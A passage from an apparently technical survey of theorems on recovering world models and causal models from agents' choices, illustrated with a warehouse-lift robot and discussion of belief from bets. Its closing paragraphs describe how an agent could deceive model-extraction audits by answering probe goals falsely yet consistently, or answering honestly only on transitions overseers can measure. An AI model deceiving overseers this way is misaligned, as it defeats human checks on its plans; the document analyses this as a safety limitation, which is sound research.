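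Letcher and colleagues give a similar example, a maze without randomness in which the only reward is at the exit. The value of a square depends on its distance from the exit, so two equally distant squares have the same value, and we can't tell from the values which of them a move leads to. If a goal gives every square a different value, that goal alone is enough to identify where each move leads. When moves have random results, the value of a move is an average over several squares, and Letcher and colleagues' guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.

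A model can predict the value of every policy correctly and still be wrong about other features of the environment. If the lift has an indicator light that never affects the reward, for example, the model can have it flash in any pattern. *Proper Value Equivalence*, by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, proves that many different models can get every policy's value right, and that the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, training the game-playing program MuZero pushes its model towards this kind of equivalence. MuZero matched or beat the best programs of its time at Go, chess and Atari video games, which is strong evidence that a model built to predict values can support very good play.

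An agent with limited capacity may even do better with a model of this kind. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues restricted the size of their models and trained some to predict transitions and others to give correct Bellman updates. Planning with the second kind produced better policies in all the small test environments, and its advantage was greatest when the models were smallest. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for planning with imperfect models, applies the same idea by requiring a predicted state only to have the right value for the current goal.

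Conversely, a model can predict accurately wherever it is tested and still be useless for planning. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model whose predictions were within 10⁻⁹ of the truth everywhere the acceptance test covered. The test did not cover the part of the environment that mattered, and planning with the model captured essentially none of the available reward.

### Checking one transition at a time

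If agents are competent at only some tasks, an observer might try to find out which transitions a given agent has mastered. Lu and colleagues do this because, by their Proposition 3.1, an imperfect deterministic policy that sees only the current state and the goal cannot have the same failure rate at every depth.

The proof relies on repeating a task on which the agent falls short. But the repeated task is a new goal, and a policy that takes the goal as an input could handle each round differently from the single task. The conclusion holds for a simpler reason. Suppose the robot's goal is to press at a shut door and, some time later, to wait at a shut door. A policy that sees only the state and the goal must do the same thing both times, so it always fails this easy goal, and its failure rate is already 1 at depth two.

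Neither argument applies to the agents in Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, which can remember what they have done. An agent with a memory could be perfect at every goal except one, and have half the best possible chance of achieving that one, so its failure rate would be 0.5 at every depth. Such an agent would be very odd. A more realistic agent is slightly wrong about the lift, and its worst failures grow with depth, so the proposition describes real agents better than its proof suggests.

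Theorem 3.2 gives a guarantee for a single transition. It uses only goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition, so the agent's failures elsewhere don't matter. The goals are the exact-count ones, in which the robot bets on exactly k or exactly k + 1 arrivals in N presses. The chance of k + 1 arrivals divided by the chance of k is

(N − k)/(k + 1) × p/(1 − p).

A robot with a failure rate of δ may choose k + 1 only if this ratio is at least 1 − δ, and may choose k only if it is at most 1/(1 − δ). For a robot that switches at three arrivals in ten presses, allowing a failure rate of 0.1 widens the range for p from 0.273–0.364 to 0.252–0.388. The theorem's error bound comes from the width of this range.

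The guarantee applies only to transitions that pass a test, and the test takes the true p as an input. The algorithm computes the range for p implied by the robot's choices and certifies the transition if the true p is inside it. This is circular as a way of discovering p. The estimates for certified transitions are accurate because the algorithm has already checked the robot's choices against the true p and rejected those inconsistent with it.

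Lu and colleagues reply that a simulator, logged data or a targeted measurement can often supply the true probability, that only the filtering step needs it, and that they aim to audit the agent, not to reconstruct the environment. That is reasonable, and an audit can be informative. For example, the choices of the robot that acts as if the lift came with probability 0.35 give an estimate of 0.351 with 100 presses. At δ = 0.1 they imply that p is at least 0.323, so the true value of 0.3 is outside the range and the transition fails. At δ = 0.2 the lower limit falls to 0.298 and the transition passes. Somebody who already knows how often the lift comes can therefore measure how wrong the robot is about it.

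However, the audit's algorithm looks only at the robot's first action for each goal, so a robot could place every bet correctly and then never go back to the lift. The certificate shows that the robot's bets are consistent with competence, but not that it would achieve the goals.

Few transitions pass the stricter tests. In the 20-state environment in which Lu and colleagues compared the error bounds, the share that passed was:

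| Failure rate allowed | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

The tightest bounds therefore apply to a small minority of transitions. The results from an Atari-based environment are hard to reconcile with the theorem. At n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the mean error was 0.053, but the theorem limits the error for a certified transition to about 0.01. Either the average includes uncertified transitions or there is a mistake somewhere.

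The researchers also gave the agent two tasks in a maze with 625 states. It planned with an explicit model estimated from 30,000 random steps. The researchers put a key and a door where the agent's transitions had passed the test, and a pen and paper where they had not. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but on the other task it walked into walls and got stuck in loops. This illustrates the certificate's purpose, but it is only one maze, and the researchers chose the locations after seeing which transitions had passed. Because the agent used this model to plan, errors in its estimates were also bound to produce bad routes.

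### Other worlds in which a bad agent looks good

An observer who assumes that an agent is competent can draw false conclusions about transitions that the agent handles badly. Suppose that somebody asks the robot to have the lift there at the next step, and it waits. In the real warehouse, its failure rate on this goal is 1. But waiting would be optimal if pressing and waiting each brought the lift with probability 0.15, so the observer would infer a world like that.

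Theorem 3.3 of Lu and colleagues limits how close such a world can be to the real one. Suppose that an agent's failure rate is above γ on some goals of depth up to n, but that in some other model its failure rate on them is at most δ, where δ is smaller than γ. Then at least one transition probability in that model is wrong by more than

(γ − δ) × best possible chance of success / ((2 − δ)n).

In the lift example, the best chance is 0.3, δ is 0, n is 1, and γ can be as close to 1 as we like. The error must therefore be at least 0.15. The invented warehouse has an error of exactly 0.15, so the lower bound is tight in this case.

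They also state that one can always construct a model that makes a bad agent look good, but their proof assumes that such a model exists. If the goal is "press now" and the robot waits, it fails in every possible world, so no model can make it look competent. The proof also works only for goals that are settled within n steps, which excludes most goals containing "eventually". It does show that if a model makes a bad agent look good, the model must be wrong by at least a certain amount. That is enough to support their practical advice to check a recovered model against the world before relying on it.

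### Competence on average

A uniform standard is demanding because an agent fails it by doing badly on a single goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) instead allows an agent to fail completely on some share of its tasks. The paper uses affordances, which are combinations of a state and an action in which the action does what it is meant to do. For a robot arm, "pick up the block" is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block but not when it is across the room. The paper's partial models predict the results of afforded actions only.

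Their measure of competence has two parts. The first is ζ, the largest acceptable gap between the best possible chance of success and the agent's own. The second, which they call δ and which is written q here to avoid confusion, is the greatest probability that a randomly drawn task of depth up to n will exceed that gap. For a deterministic agent of this kind, they prove that a partial model recovered from the policy satisfies

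P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρⁿᵋ / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)), for any ε above 0.

φ plays the same role as the error bound in Theorem 1 and comes from the same inequality, because on a probe goal an agent within the gap never chooses an option whose chance of success is below (1 − ζ)/2. The calculation gives exactly this expression for φ if n counts attempts, in which case the goals are about twice as deep as n.

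The other term allows for tasks on which the agent misses the standard. If the observer chooses the switching point that agrees with the most answers, that point can be m places too far only if at least half of the answers in between are wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of that is at most ρᵐ. For ζ = 0.2, q = 0.1 and n = 1,000, φ is 0.019, and the chance that the error exceeds 0.04 is below one in ten thousand. At q = 0.5 there is no guarantee.

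The theorem assumes that failures are independent, as Khetarpal and colleagues state, but for many agents they are not. For example, the robot that acts as if the lift came with probability 0.35 exceeds a gap of 0.2 on only 39 of the 840 probe goals for 840 presses, or about one in twenty. If its failures were independent, the theorem would put the chance of an error of 0.05 at about three in a billion. But this robot's error is always 0.05, because its 39 failures are all next to each other, right where the switch should be.

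Without independence, we can infer much less from an average. If a share q of the answers about one transition is wrong, the estimate can be off by as much as 2q in addition to φ. An average over all tasks doesn't limit q, since the failures could all concern the same transition. A robot that does well on 95 per cent of its tasks may know nothing about the lift if the lift matters to only 5 per cent of them.

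The paper's experiments address the separate question of whether partial models help with planning. In a simulated tabletop environment, a robot arm had to move blocks close together. A large language model predicted the result of each action, and a search over those predictions chose what to do. One version searched over every action, while the other searched only over actions the language model had first listed as possible. With three blocks and a budget of four simulated searches, the unrestricted version never found a successful plan. The restricted one needed 2.75 searches on average and finished the task in five steps. With seven blocks, the restricted version earned an average reward of 0.21, compared with −0.84 for the unrestricted one.

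These results are averages over four runs. The restricted version did not save any calls to the language model, needing 43 with three blocks while the other version needed 40. The researchers got the predictions by prompting the language model rather than recovering them from a competent agent's choices, so their theorem remains untested.

Restricting a search to fewer actions helps because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. If a task needs a particular sequence of five actions and there are ten to choose from, random search finds it on average once in 100,000 tries. With three to choose from, it takes 243. But if those three omit a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give omitted actions a small probability. They prove that a version that adjusts this probability automatically needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many samples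 as the best fixed setting for each task, where L is the length of the sequence. For five actions, that factor is about 35.

### Failing with the right model

The same paper shows that a robot can fail even when its model is perfect. In a preliminary test with three blocks, the search used the simulator itself as its model, and the researchers varied the accuracy of the list of actions it considered. When the list was badly wrong and the search budget was small, the robot failed. Somebody who saw only the failures might have concluded that the robot lacked an accurate model of how blocks behave.

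Lu and colleagues make no claim about what an agent knows of the transitions that fail their test, because the agent could have a wrong model or could be planning badly with a correct one. An agent's training tasks are also an unreliable guide to what it knows. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated arm to particular positions, then recovered a model of the arm from the agents' Q-values. New policies trained only inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the original agents were never trained to do. Four position goals were enough to produce this result. The original agents had no way to pursue a speed, so testing their behaviour would not have revealed that their Q-values contained the information needed to reach one.

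Easier questions can sometimes separate the two explanations. If the robot bets correctly on ten presses of the lift button but fails at a long delivery that involves the lift, its estimate is probably good and its planning is probably at fault. If its bets switch back and forth between "few" and "many" as k rises, no single estimate for the lift can explain them.

Consistent answers are harder to interpret. The robot that halves the value of success with each step of delay answers the probe goals for many presses roughly as if the lift came with probability 0.18. A flawless planner with the wrong probability would give much the same answers, so they don't show whether the robot has the wrong probability or has the correct 0.3 and values later success less.

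## Adapting to a changed environment and learning causes

The agents in Theorem 1 face new goals in an environment that never changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the goal fixed and change the environment. They prove that if an agent copes well with a wide enough range of changes, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices.

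### A warning lamp beside the lift

Suppose that the warehouse lift sometimes breaks down overnight, and that a warning lamp stands beside it. Over many mornings, the two states occur together with these frequencies:

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| Lift broken | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lift working | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Two explanations fit this table equally well. Either a fault in the lift usually lights the lamp, or the lamp comes on for some other reason and usually blows the lift's fuse.

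A causal graph records the difference by drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, with no loops. Adding the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes makes it a causal Bayesian network. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves everything else alone. For example, if somebody switches the lamp off by hand, the lift still works on only half of all mornings in the first story, but on four out of five in the second.

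The robot must take a parcel upstairs. Choosing the lift earns 1 if the lift works and 0 if it is broken, while the stairs always earn 0.6. On ordinary mornings the robot should take the lift when the lamp is dark and the stairs when it is lit, which it can do without knowing which story is true. If someone tells it they have switched the lamp off, it should take the stairs in the first story and the lift in the second.

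### The theorem

Richens and Everitt study tasks with one decision, a known payoff, and any number of other variables, of which the agent may see only some. They assume the decision doesn't affect the variables the payoff depends on. For instance, the lift doesn't get mended or broken because the robot chooses it. They also assume no single policy is best for all probabilities, since an agent with such a policy would never have to adapt.

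The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping it. An intervention that made the lamp respond to the lift would be unsuitable, because the observer doesn't yet know whether the lamp controls the lift, and if it does, the intervention would create a loop. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of local interventions and with losing access to some of its inputs. It learns which change is in force but cannot practise in the changed environment.

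An agent's regret under a change is the best possible expected payoff minus its own. If the regret is zero under every change, the observer can recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff, directly or through what the agent sees. If the regret is at most some small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The theorem holds for "almost all" tasks, which excludes those that depend on exact coincidences. For example, a variable that changed the spread of the payoff but never its average would not affect the agent's decisions.

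Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under every such change. Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms, even if nobody can observe the diseases directly.

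### Finding the mixture at which the agent changes its mind

Suppose that the first story is true, and the observer wants to know w, the chance that the lift works when somebody has switched the lamp off. The observer knows the payoffs. Told about the lamp, the robot takes the stairs, so the observer needs a second change under which it would take the lift, such as a repair. The observer then tells the robot that somebody has switched the lamp off and, with probability 1 − q, has also repaired the lift. The lift is now worth

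q × w + (1 − q),

and the stairs are still worth 0.6. The two are equal when q = 0.4/(1 − w). A perfect robot takes the lift for small q and changes to the stairs at q = 0.8, so w is 0.5. Repeating the procedure with the lamp switched on by hand gives 0.5 again, so the lamp has no effect on the lift. Had the second story been true, the two answers would have been 0.8 and 0.2.

To test for an arrow from the lift to the lamp, the observer uses the robot's reaction to a lit lamp. With probability q somebody has broken the lift and left the lamp alone, and otherwise somebody has repaired the lift and switched the lamp on. If a broken lift lights the lamp with probability r, the robot should change its decision when 0.4(1 − q) equals 0.6qr. It does so at q = 5/11, so r is 0.8. The same method gives a probability of 0.2 for a working lift, so the lift does affect the lamp. With longer causal chains,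 the proof starts from the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back, using each result to calculate the next.

The mixing probability plays the role that the number of arrivals k played in the probe goals. The observer can vary it as finely as necessary, so accuracy depends only on the regret, not on goal depth. A robot with a regret of up to 0.04 could change its decision anywhere between q = 0.72 and q = 0.88, which would put w between 0.44 and 0.55. When the ranges for two settings of a possible cause overlap, the observer leaves that cause's arrow out of the graph. The recovered graph can therefore miss weak causes but never contains false ones.

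Richens and Everitt tested a simple version on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables and two possible decisions. They simulated the agents by working out the best decision from the true model and choosing at random whenever both decisions fell within the regret allowance. Even when the allowance was 30 per cent of the difference in payoff between the decisions, the algorithm found the right graph about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random guess between the two directions. Like the goal-based experiments, this tests the recovery procedure and doesn't show that training would produce such agents.

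### New goals and new environments

The lamp also shows why changes to the environment require more knowledge than changes of goal. Suppose that the lift and the lamp take new states every night, with the frequencies in the table, whatever the robot does. Those four frequencies then make up the robot's whole table of transition probabilities, and they are enough for it to plan perfectly for any goal of the kind in Theorem 1, such as eventually seeing a working lift beside a lit lamp. But they fit both causal directions, so the robot can do this without knowing whether the lift affects the lamp or the lamp affects the lift. Richens and colleagues show more generally that when the state consists of two variables, X and Y, almost every transition table is compatible with either variable causing the other within the same time step.

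From this and the earlier theorem, they concluded that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The extra knowledge concerns changes that the agent can't make itself. If the robot could switch the lamp off, its transition table would have to include the results of doing so, and those differ between the two stories.

The two theorems cover different tasks, because the original result on changed environments excludes those in which the agent's actions affect what it is rewarded for, such as pressing a button to call a lift. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, and applied their results to sequences of decisions in partly hidden environments. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on assuming that the robot's actions have no effect on what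 it is rewarded for.

### Effects of actions, and what would have happened otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: which things occur together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi asks which of these levels an agent's choices between goals can reveal.

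Nayebi's first theorem covers agents that may choose at random, in fully visible environments where every state is reachable and actions make some difference. It uses the same probe goals as Theorem 1 but limits only the average failure rate over all of them, written δ̄. The argument separates close bets from clear-cut ones. A robot that chooses the wrong side of a 0.85 to 0.15 bet one time in ten has a failure rate of 0.08 on that bet, so a low average leaves little room for such mistakes. On close bets the robot may do as it likes, but there are few of them. If a bet counts as clear-cut when the better side has a chance of at least 0.75, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

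1.73/√N + 1.5 × δ̄,

where N is the number of attempts, plus a term that shrinks as 1/N.

The second term doesn't shrink with N, because an agent could be badly wrong about a small share of transitions at every depth. Khetarpal and colleagues had to assume that failures were independent to get a guarantee for a single transition. Nayebi doesn't need that assumption, but the guarantee covers only the average error over all transitions, including those that never happen. In the random environment that Richens and colleagues used, at least three quarters of the combinations of state, action and next state had probability zero. An agent that got all of those right could have an average error on the others four times as large as the overall average.

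Nayebi's corollary interprets the recovered table causally. If choosing an action has the same effect as having it forced from outside, the table gives the effects of interventions, the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. This assumption would fail if a hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Nayebi correctly says that Richens and Everitt reach the same level under stronger assumptions, but they recover a different part of it. Nayebi's corollary gives the effects of the agent's own actions and, as Nayebi notes, doesn't show whether the lamp affects the lift.

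Choices between these goals don't reveal facts at the third level, even if the agent is perfect. Nayebi's proof uses two worlds that we can picture as a lift panel with two buttons. In one world, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lift comes, whichever button the robot presses. In the other, the coin toss decides which of the two buttons will work this time. Each button brings the lift half the time in both worlds, so the transition tables are identical and so are the best choices for every goal. Suppose the robot presses the left button and the lift comes. Pressing the right button instead would also have brought the lift in the first world, but not in the second. To work out what another action would have done, the observer needs to know how the same chance event would have affected the result of each action. The difficulty disappears only when the current state and the action fully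 determine the next state.

The remaining theorems concern hidden states, where the bets are about future observations. An agent with a low average failure rate must usually choose the right side of clear-cut bets, which is close to restating the assumption. Adding lottery tickets, as described earlier, lets an observer recover the actual probabilities. If a fixed list of such predictions is enough to calculate all the others by weighted sums, the observer can also recover the rule for updating them after each new observation. Suppose that two histories end in the same observation, but a bet has a 0.9 chance of success after one and a 0.1 chance after the other, so the agent should choose opposite sides. An agent whose memory treats the two histories alike must have an average failure rate of at least 0.44 across the two cases.

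### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

An agent that chooses well whatever anybody does to the lamp or the lift seems, by definition, to know what causes what. Richens and colleagues come close to saying this when they discuss experiments that alter an agent's internal state. They write that assuming good behaviour under interventions is "tantamount to assuming" a causal world model, and they cite Richens and Everitt's theorem as the reason.

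The defence is that we can measure competence but can't see knowledge directly. Somebody can switch the lamp off, let the robot choose, and count the parcels that arrive. The premise concerns only the payoffs from one decision, while the conclusion covers relations among variables that the robot and the observer may never see. Richens and Everitt were also careful to avoid a different circularity. Earlier work on transferring knowledge between environments had assumed that all of an agent's background assumptions took the form of causal graphs, and they point out that deriving a need for causal models from this would be "proof by assumption".

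The defence works in principle, but certifying the regret is hard for the same reason as certifying a failure rate, because the tester must already know the fact being tested. Here, that is how often the lift works with the lamp switched off. The theorem is more useful for showing what training can't achieve. Watching the lamp and the lift for years without touching either would produce only the table of frequencies. Without further assumptions about how causes behave, no training method could use that table alone to guarantee a robot that copes with interventions on both. Richens and Everitt make the same point about programs that learn to predict labels from examples.

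Another objection is that real agents must use their senses to work out what has changed, whereas the agents in the proof receive the intervention as an input. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a forum post that explains the proof, makes this point and adds that the range of interventions is very broad, since mixtures can give a variable any distribution. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping with a known one, so the theorem also covers any agent that can cope with unknown changes.

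That is correct, but the theorem may then apply to few agents. Suppose the first story is true and the robot sees a dark lamp without knowing whether somebody switched it off. It should take the stairs if somebody did and the lift otherwise. Even if it chooses at random, its regret must be at least 0.05 in one of the two situations, so a robot that relies on its senses can't meet a stricter limit on regret, however much it knows about causes.

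### How many questions the observer must ask

The proof also assumes the observer has unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. *Math for AI safety* poses the practical version as an open problem, in which each question returns only a single action sampled from the policy. The problem is to find how many questions are needed to determine the graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the regret.

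For a perfect robot that always answers the same way, halving the range of q ten times locates one switch to within 0.001. But the general proof needs a switch for each setting of all the other variables, which could mean 5,120 switches for ten two-valued variables. A robot that chooses at random near the switch also gives noisy answers. Because the proof uses the estimates for variables near the payoff to calculate the ones further back, errors can accumulate along a chain. The survey suggests starting with two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the robot's behaviour and measure how the procedure degrades when it has only samples.

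## Whether the recovered model is the agent's own belief

An observer who gives the warehouse robot probe goals might want to know how often the lift comes, or how often the robot thinks it comes. The two figures are the same if the robot is well informed, but they differ for the robot that acts as if the lift came with probability 0.35. With 840 presses, that robot switches from waiting to pressing at 294 arrivals, so the procedure returns 294/840, or 0.35. This matches the robot's assumption but differs from the lift's true probability by 0.05.

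Theorem 1 defines competence by performance in the real environment, so its bound limits how far the estimate can be from the lift's true figure of 0.3. On the 840-press goals, this robot's worst failure rate is about 0.999, and at that rate the bound allows an error of about 0.5. The theorem guarantees almost nothing here, even though the procedure recovers the robot's own figure exactly. Calling that figure a belief requires different assumptions, which philosophers and economists have debated for a century.

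### Reading beliefs from bets

Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails, and who doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, presumably thinks heads is likelier. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a way to derive numbers for people's beliefs and desires from such choices. Bradley (2004) explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that the method first finds a proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as not, and whose truth makes no difference to them. Gambles on that proposition then measure how much they want various things. If they value a sure £40 exactly as much as an even chance of £100 or nothing, then £40 lies halfway between nothing and £100 on their own scale. Once the observer knows the strength of their desires, their choices between other gambles reveal their degrees of belief.

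De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, inferred degrees of belief directly from betting odds. Somebody who would pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 if the lift comes believes to degree 0.3 that it will come. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, notes that this works only for people who are neutral about risk. A cautious person with the same belief might pay at most 25p.

The best-known version is Leonard Savage's, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains in detail. Savage's agent ranks acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Savage defines the agent as considering one event more likely than another if it would rather stake a prize on the first. He proved that if the ranking obeys six axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities that, combined with a scale of desires,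 makes the agent always prefer the act with the higher expected value. One axiom requires the ranking to be complete and consistent. Another requires that the size of the prize never changes which event the agent would rather bet on.

The sixth axiom in effect requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which repeated coin tosses can supply. The tosses also turn comparisons between bets into probabilities. Four tosses have 16 equally likely sequences. If an agent prefers betting on the lift to betting on four of those sequences, but prefers betting on five of them to betting on the lift, it puts the lift's chance between 0.25 and 0.31. Each extra toss halves the range. The sequences serve the same purpose as Nayebi's lottery tickets.

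### Beliefs for an agent that has learned nothing

Savage's theorem shows that an agent with the right preferences chooses *as if* it had certain beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that an observer may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the lift door to decide whether to press the button or wait. An observer can describe it as wanting the lift and believing that pressing and waiting work equally well, which would make tossing a coin rational. But the robot has learned nothing about the lift, and the observer could have given the same description before the robot was built. These beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the robot, like the doorstop's beliefs in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues.

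Philosophers have made a similar point about people. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, somebody might hold degrees of belief equal to the squares of Savage's probabilities and always bet on the event with the larger one. They would make the same bets for equal prizes, but their degrees of belief in heads and tails on a fair coin would add up to a half. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the fitted probabilities might not be the agent's real beliefs, but suggest that real beliefs are still the best explanation of the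 preferences. That seems reasonable for a person whose bets on hundreds of unrelated events fit together, but for the robot with the coin, the coin is a better explanation.

A probe goal resembles one of Savage's bets, since the robot stakes the same prize, success at the goal, on either "few" arrivals or "many". But Theorem 1 requires the bets to be good given how the lift really behaves, rather than consistent with each other. A robot that has learned nothing can meet that requirement only by luck.

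### A version about the agent's own model

Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of Theorem 1 that recovers the agent's opinion. It assumes that the agent has a model, M, and replaces the real environment with M in the definition of competence:

agent's chance of success according to M ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance according to M.

The proof still works because it only compares chances calculated from a transition probability, whether that probability is 0.3 or 0.35. The same algorithm then returns M, with the same error bound. Calculated from the probabilities it believes, the misinformed robot's failure rate is zero, so with 840 presses the bound guarantees that the algorithm recovers its belief to within 0.016.

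This variant requires much less of the agent than Savage's theory does. Savage's agent must rank every act, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. A policy contains only the agent's choices among the actions available to it. The variant also tolerates bad planning, up to δ, and doesn't require the rationality axioms, which Richens and colleagues say most current AI systems violate.

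The variant can't show that capable agents must have world models because, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, its condition amounts to assuming that the agent has one. It can be used only to measure the beliefs of an agent that already has a world model.

An observer can still test the assumption, because one figure has to explain all the robot's answers. A robot that switches at 3 arrivals in 10 presses must put the lift's chance of arriving between 0.259 and 0.355. If it then switches at 100 in 168, which implies a figure of about 0.6, no single belief fits both answers. The robot with the coin also fails the test, because it treats "few" and "many" as equally good at every k, and no fixed chance of arrival makes them equally likely every time. An observer could explain its answers only by supposing that it believes in a different kind of lift, one that is equally likely to be broken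 all day or to come at every press.

A broken robot that always presses would pass the first test, and the observer would conclude that it believes the lift never comes. The observer can then swap the opening actions, so that pressing means "many". The broken robot still presses, which now implies a belief that the lift nearly always comes and contradicts the first result. Passing both tests is decent evidence that something keeps a robot's choices consistent with a single figure, though the robot may not store that figure anywhere.

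### When the goal is unknown too

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows how the environment works and infers the agent's goal from its behavior. Richens and colleagues present this, planning and their Theorem 1 as three versions of one problem. Planning derives the policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy, and Theorem 1 derives the environment from the policy and the goals.

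To identify the robot's reward, the observer needs its best policy in several environments, just as Theorem 1 needs its choices for several goals to recover a world model. Suppose the observer knows that the lift comes with probability 0.3 and sees the robot take the stairs, which are quicker on average. The robot may want to be quick, or it may just like stairs. In a building where the lift comes nine times in ten, a robot in a hurry would take the lift, but one that liked stairs would still climb them.

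Suppose the observer knows neither the robot's goal nor its beliefs. If the robot climbs the stairs in the building with the good lift, it may like stairs, or it may be in a hurry and think the lift is unreliable.

Although the observer chooses the goals in Theorem 1, a robot may not value them as the observer intended. The robot that discounts later success, for example, knows the correct probability is 0.3 but answers as if it were 0.18. In a blog post on the theorem, kosti gives a simpler example. A player chooses between two bets on a ten-sided die. One pays $50 if the die shows 1, and the other pays a smaller sum, which the observer gradually raises, if it shows anything else. A player who knows the odds and wants the most money on average changes bets at $5.56. If the player changes only at $10, the observer would naturally infer that they think the chance of a 1 is one in six. As kosti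 points out, they might instead know the odds and be playing badly. They might also know the odds, play perfectly and want $50 nine times as much as $10, perhaps because they need something that costs $50.

The problem gets worse if the agent cares about the events it is betting on. In Baccelli's example, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that he thinks has an even chance of success. If she dies he will become much more cautious, which Baccelli represents by making a sum of money worth only its square root to him. Suppose he can choose between winning 100 if the operation fails and winning 100 if some other event happens, one that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she survives. The bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he appears to think the other event is more likely than failure. With a prize of 9 the values are 1.5 and 0.9,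 so he appears to think failure is more likely, although his beliefs haven't changed. Baccelli argues that no complete solution can rely on choices alone, and that the observer also needs to know the person's preferences about things they could never choose between.

### Predicting the agent somewhere new

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent once its environment changes. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the agent chooses the best action according to a causal model, that the observer knows what the agent is maximising, and that the agent correctly predicts the results of its decisions in its training environment. They call this last assumption grounding.

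In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure, and among those patients B works for everyone and A for half. The system then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has already corrected. Its training covers the 40 per cent who would have had good blood pressure anyway, but not how A or B works in the other 60 per cent after the drug has corrected theirs. Across all patients, B might work for anywhere between 40 and 100 per cent, and A for between 20 and 80. The system would behave the same way in training whether its model made B better by 80 percentage points or A better by 40.

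An observer can predict more if the new condition was common in training. If 90 per cent of patients had started with good blood pressure, and the results among them were the same, B would work for at least 90 per cent and A for at most 55, so the observer could rule out A. But if the system knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and nobody knows what, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision. An observer can also never establish from behaviour whether the system considers a decision fair, meaning it would expect the same result for the same person if they belonged to a different group.

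Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that learned to maximise something other than what the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the system's behaviour in training doesn't narrow down what it will do elsewhere. If the system's own measure of health is good at least 90 per cent of the time when the observer's is good, behaviour in training does narrow it down, but less than if the two measures were the same. A could then be better by up to 64 points instead of 40.

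### Extracting a model to check an agent's plans

Several AI safety proposals depend on an accurate predictive model, so that people can check an agent's plans before it acts. Richens and colleagues expect that capable agents may outpace people's ability to build such models, and suggest extracting them from the agents instead. They argue that extraction would work best on agents that are good at long tasks, where agents are also more likely to find ways to game their objectives.

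The guarantee holds only if the agent does its best on the probe goals. A robot that knew the lift came with probability 0.3 could answer as if it were 0.6, and its answers would agree at every depth and pass the consistency tests above. On the ten-press goal with k = 5, it would wait, with a 0.047 chance of success, instead of pressing, with a 0.953 chance. Its failure rate would be 0.95, so the theorem wouldn't support the estimate, but the observer couldn't know this without knowing the true probability. Running the goals to the end and counting the successes would reveal the failures, but by then the observer would have seen enough presses to measure the lift's probability directly.

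An honest agent poses a different problem, because checking its plans against its own model can't reveal errors in the model. Suppose the robot may promise a delivery only if the lift has at least an 85 per cent chance of coming within five presses. The misinformed robot's figure of 0.35 per press gives a chance of 88 per cent, but the true chance is 83 per cent, so the plan passes the check even though it breaks the rule. Supervisors most want to know about errors like this, and to find them they need an independent measurement of the lift. They may not have one in an environment that people can't model, which is where Richens and colleagues hope extraction will help.

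Extraction is more useful when the agent is well informed and people doubt its aims. If the robot's answers show that it thinks a plan would flood the basement, people can stop the plan even if they hadn't known about the risk. But this is also when the robot has most reason to hide what it knows. People could first test it on transitions they can measure, and trust its other answers if those are right. However, a robot that could tell which transitions they had measured could answer honestly only on those.

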